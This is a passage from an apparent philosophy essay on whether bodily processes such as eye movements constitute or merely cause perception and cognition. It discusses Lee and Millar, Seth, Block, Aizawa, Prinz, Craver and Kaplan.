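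Lee and Millar consider two difficulties. One comes from the neuroscientist Anil Seth's suggestion that the brain uses an internal model to predict how sensory signals would change if the person moved. This could explain how people master sensorimotor rules, but it seems to involve representations, whereas many sensorimotor theorists hold that perceiving is a relation to the world and not a representation of it. Lee and Millar say these theorists could give up the claim that perceiving is a relation, deny that Seth's models are representations, or hold that a person can be directly related to a tomato while parts of her brain represent it. Lee and Millar regard the last option as the most conciliatory.

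The other difficulty, which bears more directly on constitution, is that scientists sometimes change their minds about what they are explaining once they understand the mechanism, as they did several times with memory. They might likewise conclude that perceptual experience happens entirely inside the organism. Lee and Millar reply that this depends on future findings, and that the sensorimotor theorist and the mechanist may mean different things by "constitute".

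Their argument shows that a sensorimotor theorist can accept mechanistic explanation. It gives little support to the theory itself, because the fingers and the sponge are part of the explanation only because of how they describe what needs explaining. Block would describe what needs explaining as an experience a woman could also have in a dream. The mechanisms would then be whatever dreaming of softness and squeezing a sponge have in common, which does not include the sponge.

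### What happens to "merely causal"

If a constituent is something that lies causally between two events, an input and an output, then every constituent is an effect of the input and a cause of the output. Block and Aizawa can therefore no longer object to counting a bodily process as a constituent just because it is a cause. Their opponents can agree that eye movements are causes and ask whether they come between the input and the output.

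So the objection has to be more specific. Prinz's comparison with a motion-sensitive lamp shows how it could be, because the movement happens before the light comes on. Applied to eye movements, the comparison implies that seeing starts after the eyes move. Anyone who defends this needs an account of when seeing starts, and calling the movement "causal" does not provide one.

Block has another option, because he never defined constitution by inputs and outputs. Craver and his colleagues accept that there are kinds of composition other than the one they describe, so Block can say he was asking about one of those. His contrast between causing and constituting would then still hold. But matched experiments would be no evidence for or against his view that experience is entirely in the brain, because they would test a different relation.

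Aizawa's position is more open to challenge, because he and Adams present the claim that cognition occurs only in the brain as an empirical one. He can say that copying blocks is a behaviour that includes several cognitive processes separated by eye movements. He can appeal to the mark of the cognitive that he and Adams proposed to explain why the eye movements are not cognitive. Kaplan had turned to experiments partly to avoid arguing about such a mark, but his side still needs its own reason to treat the whole task as one mental process. Its best reason is that people trade off looking against remembering.
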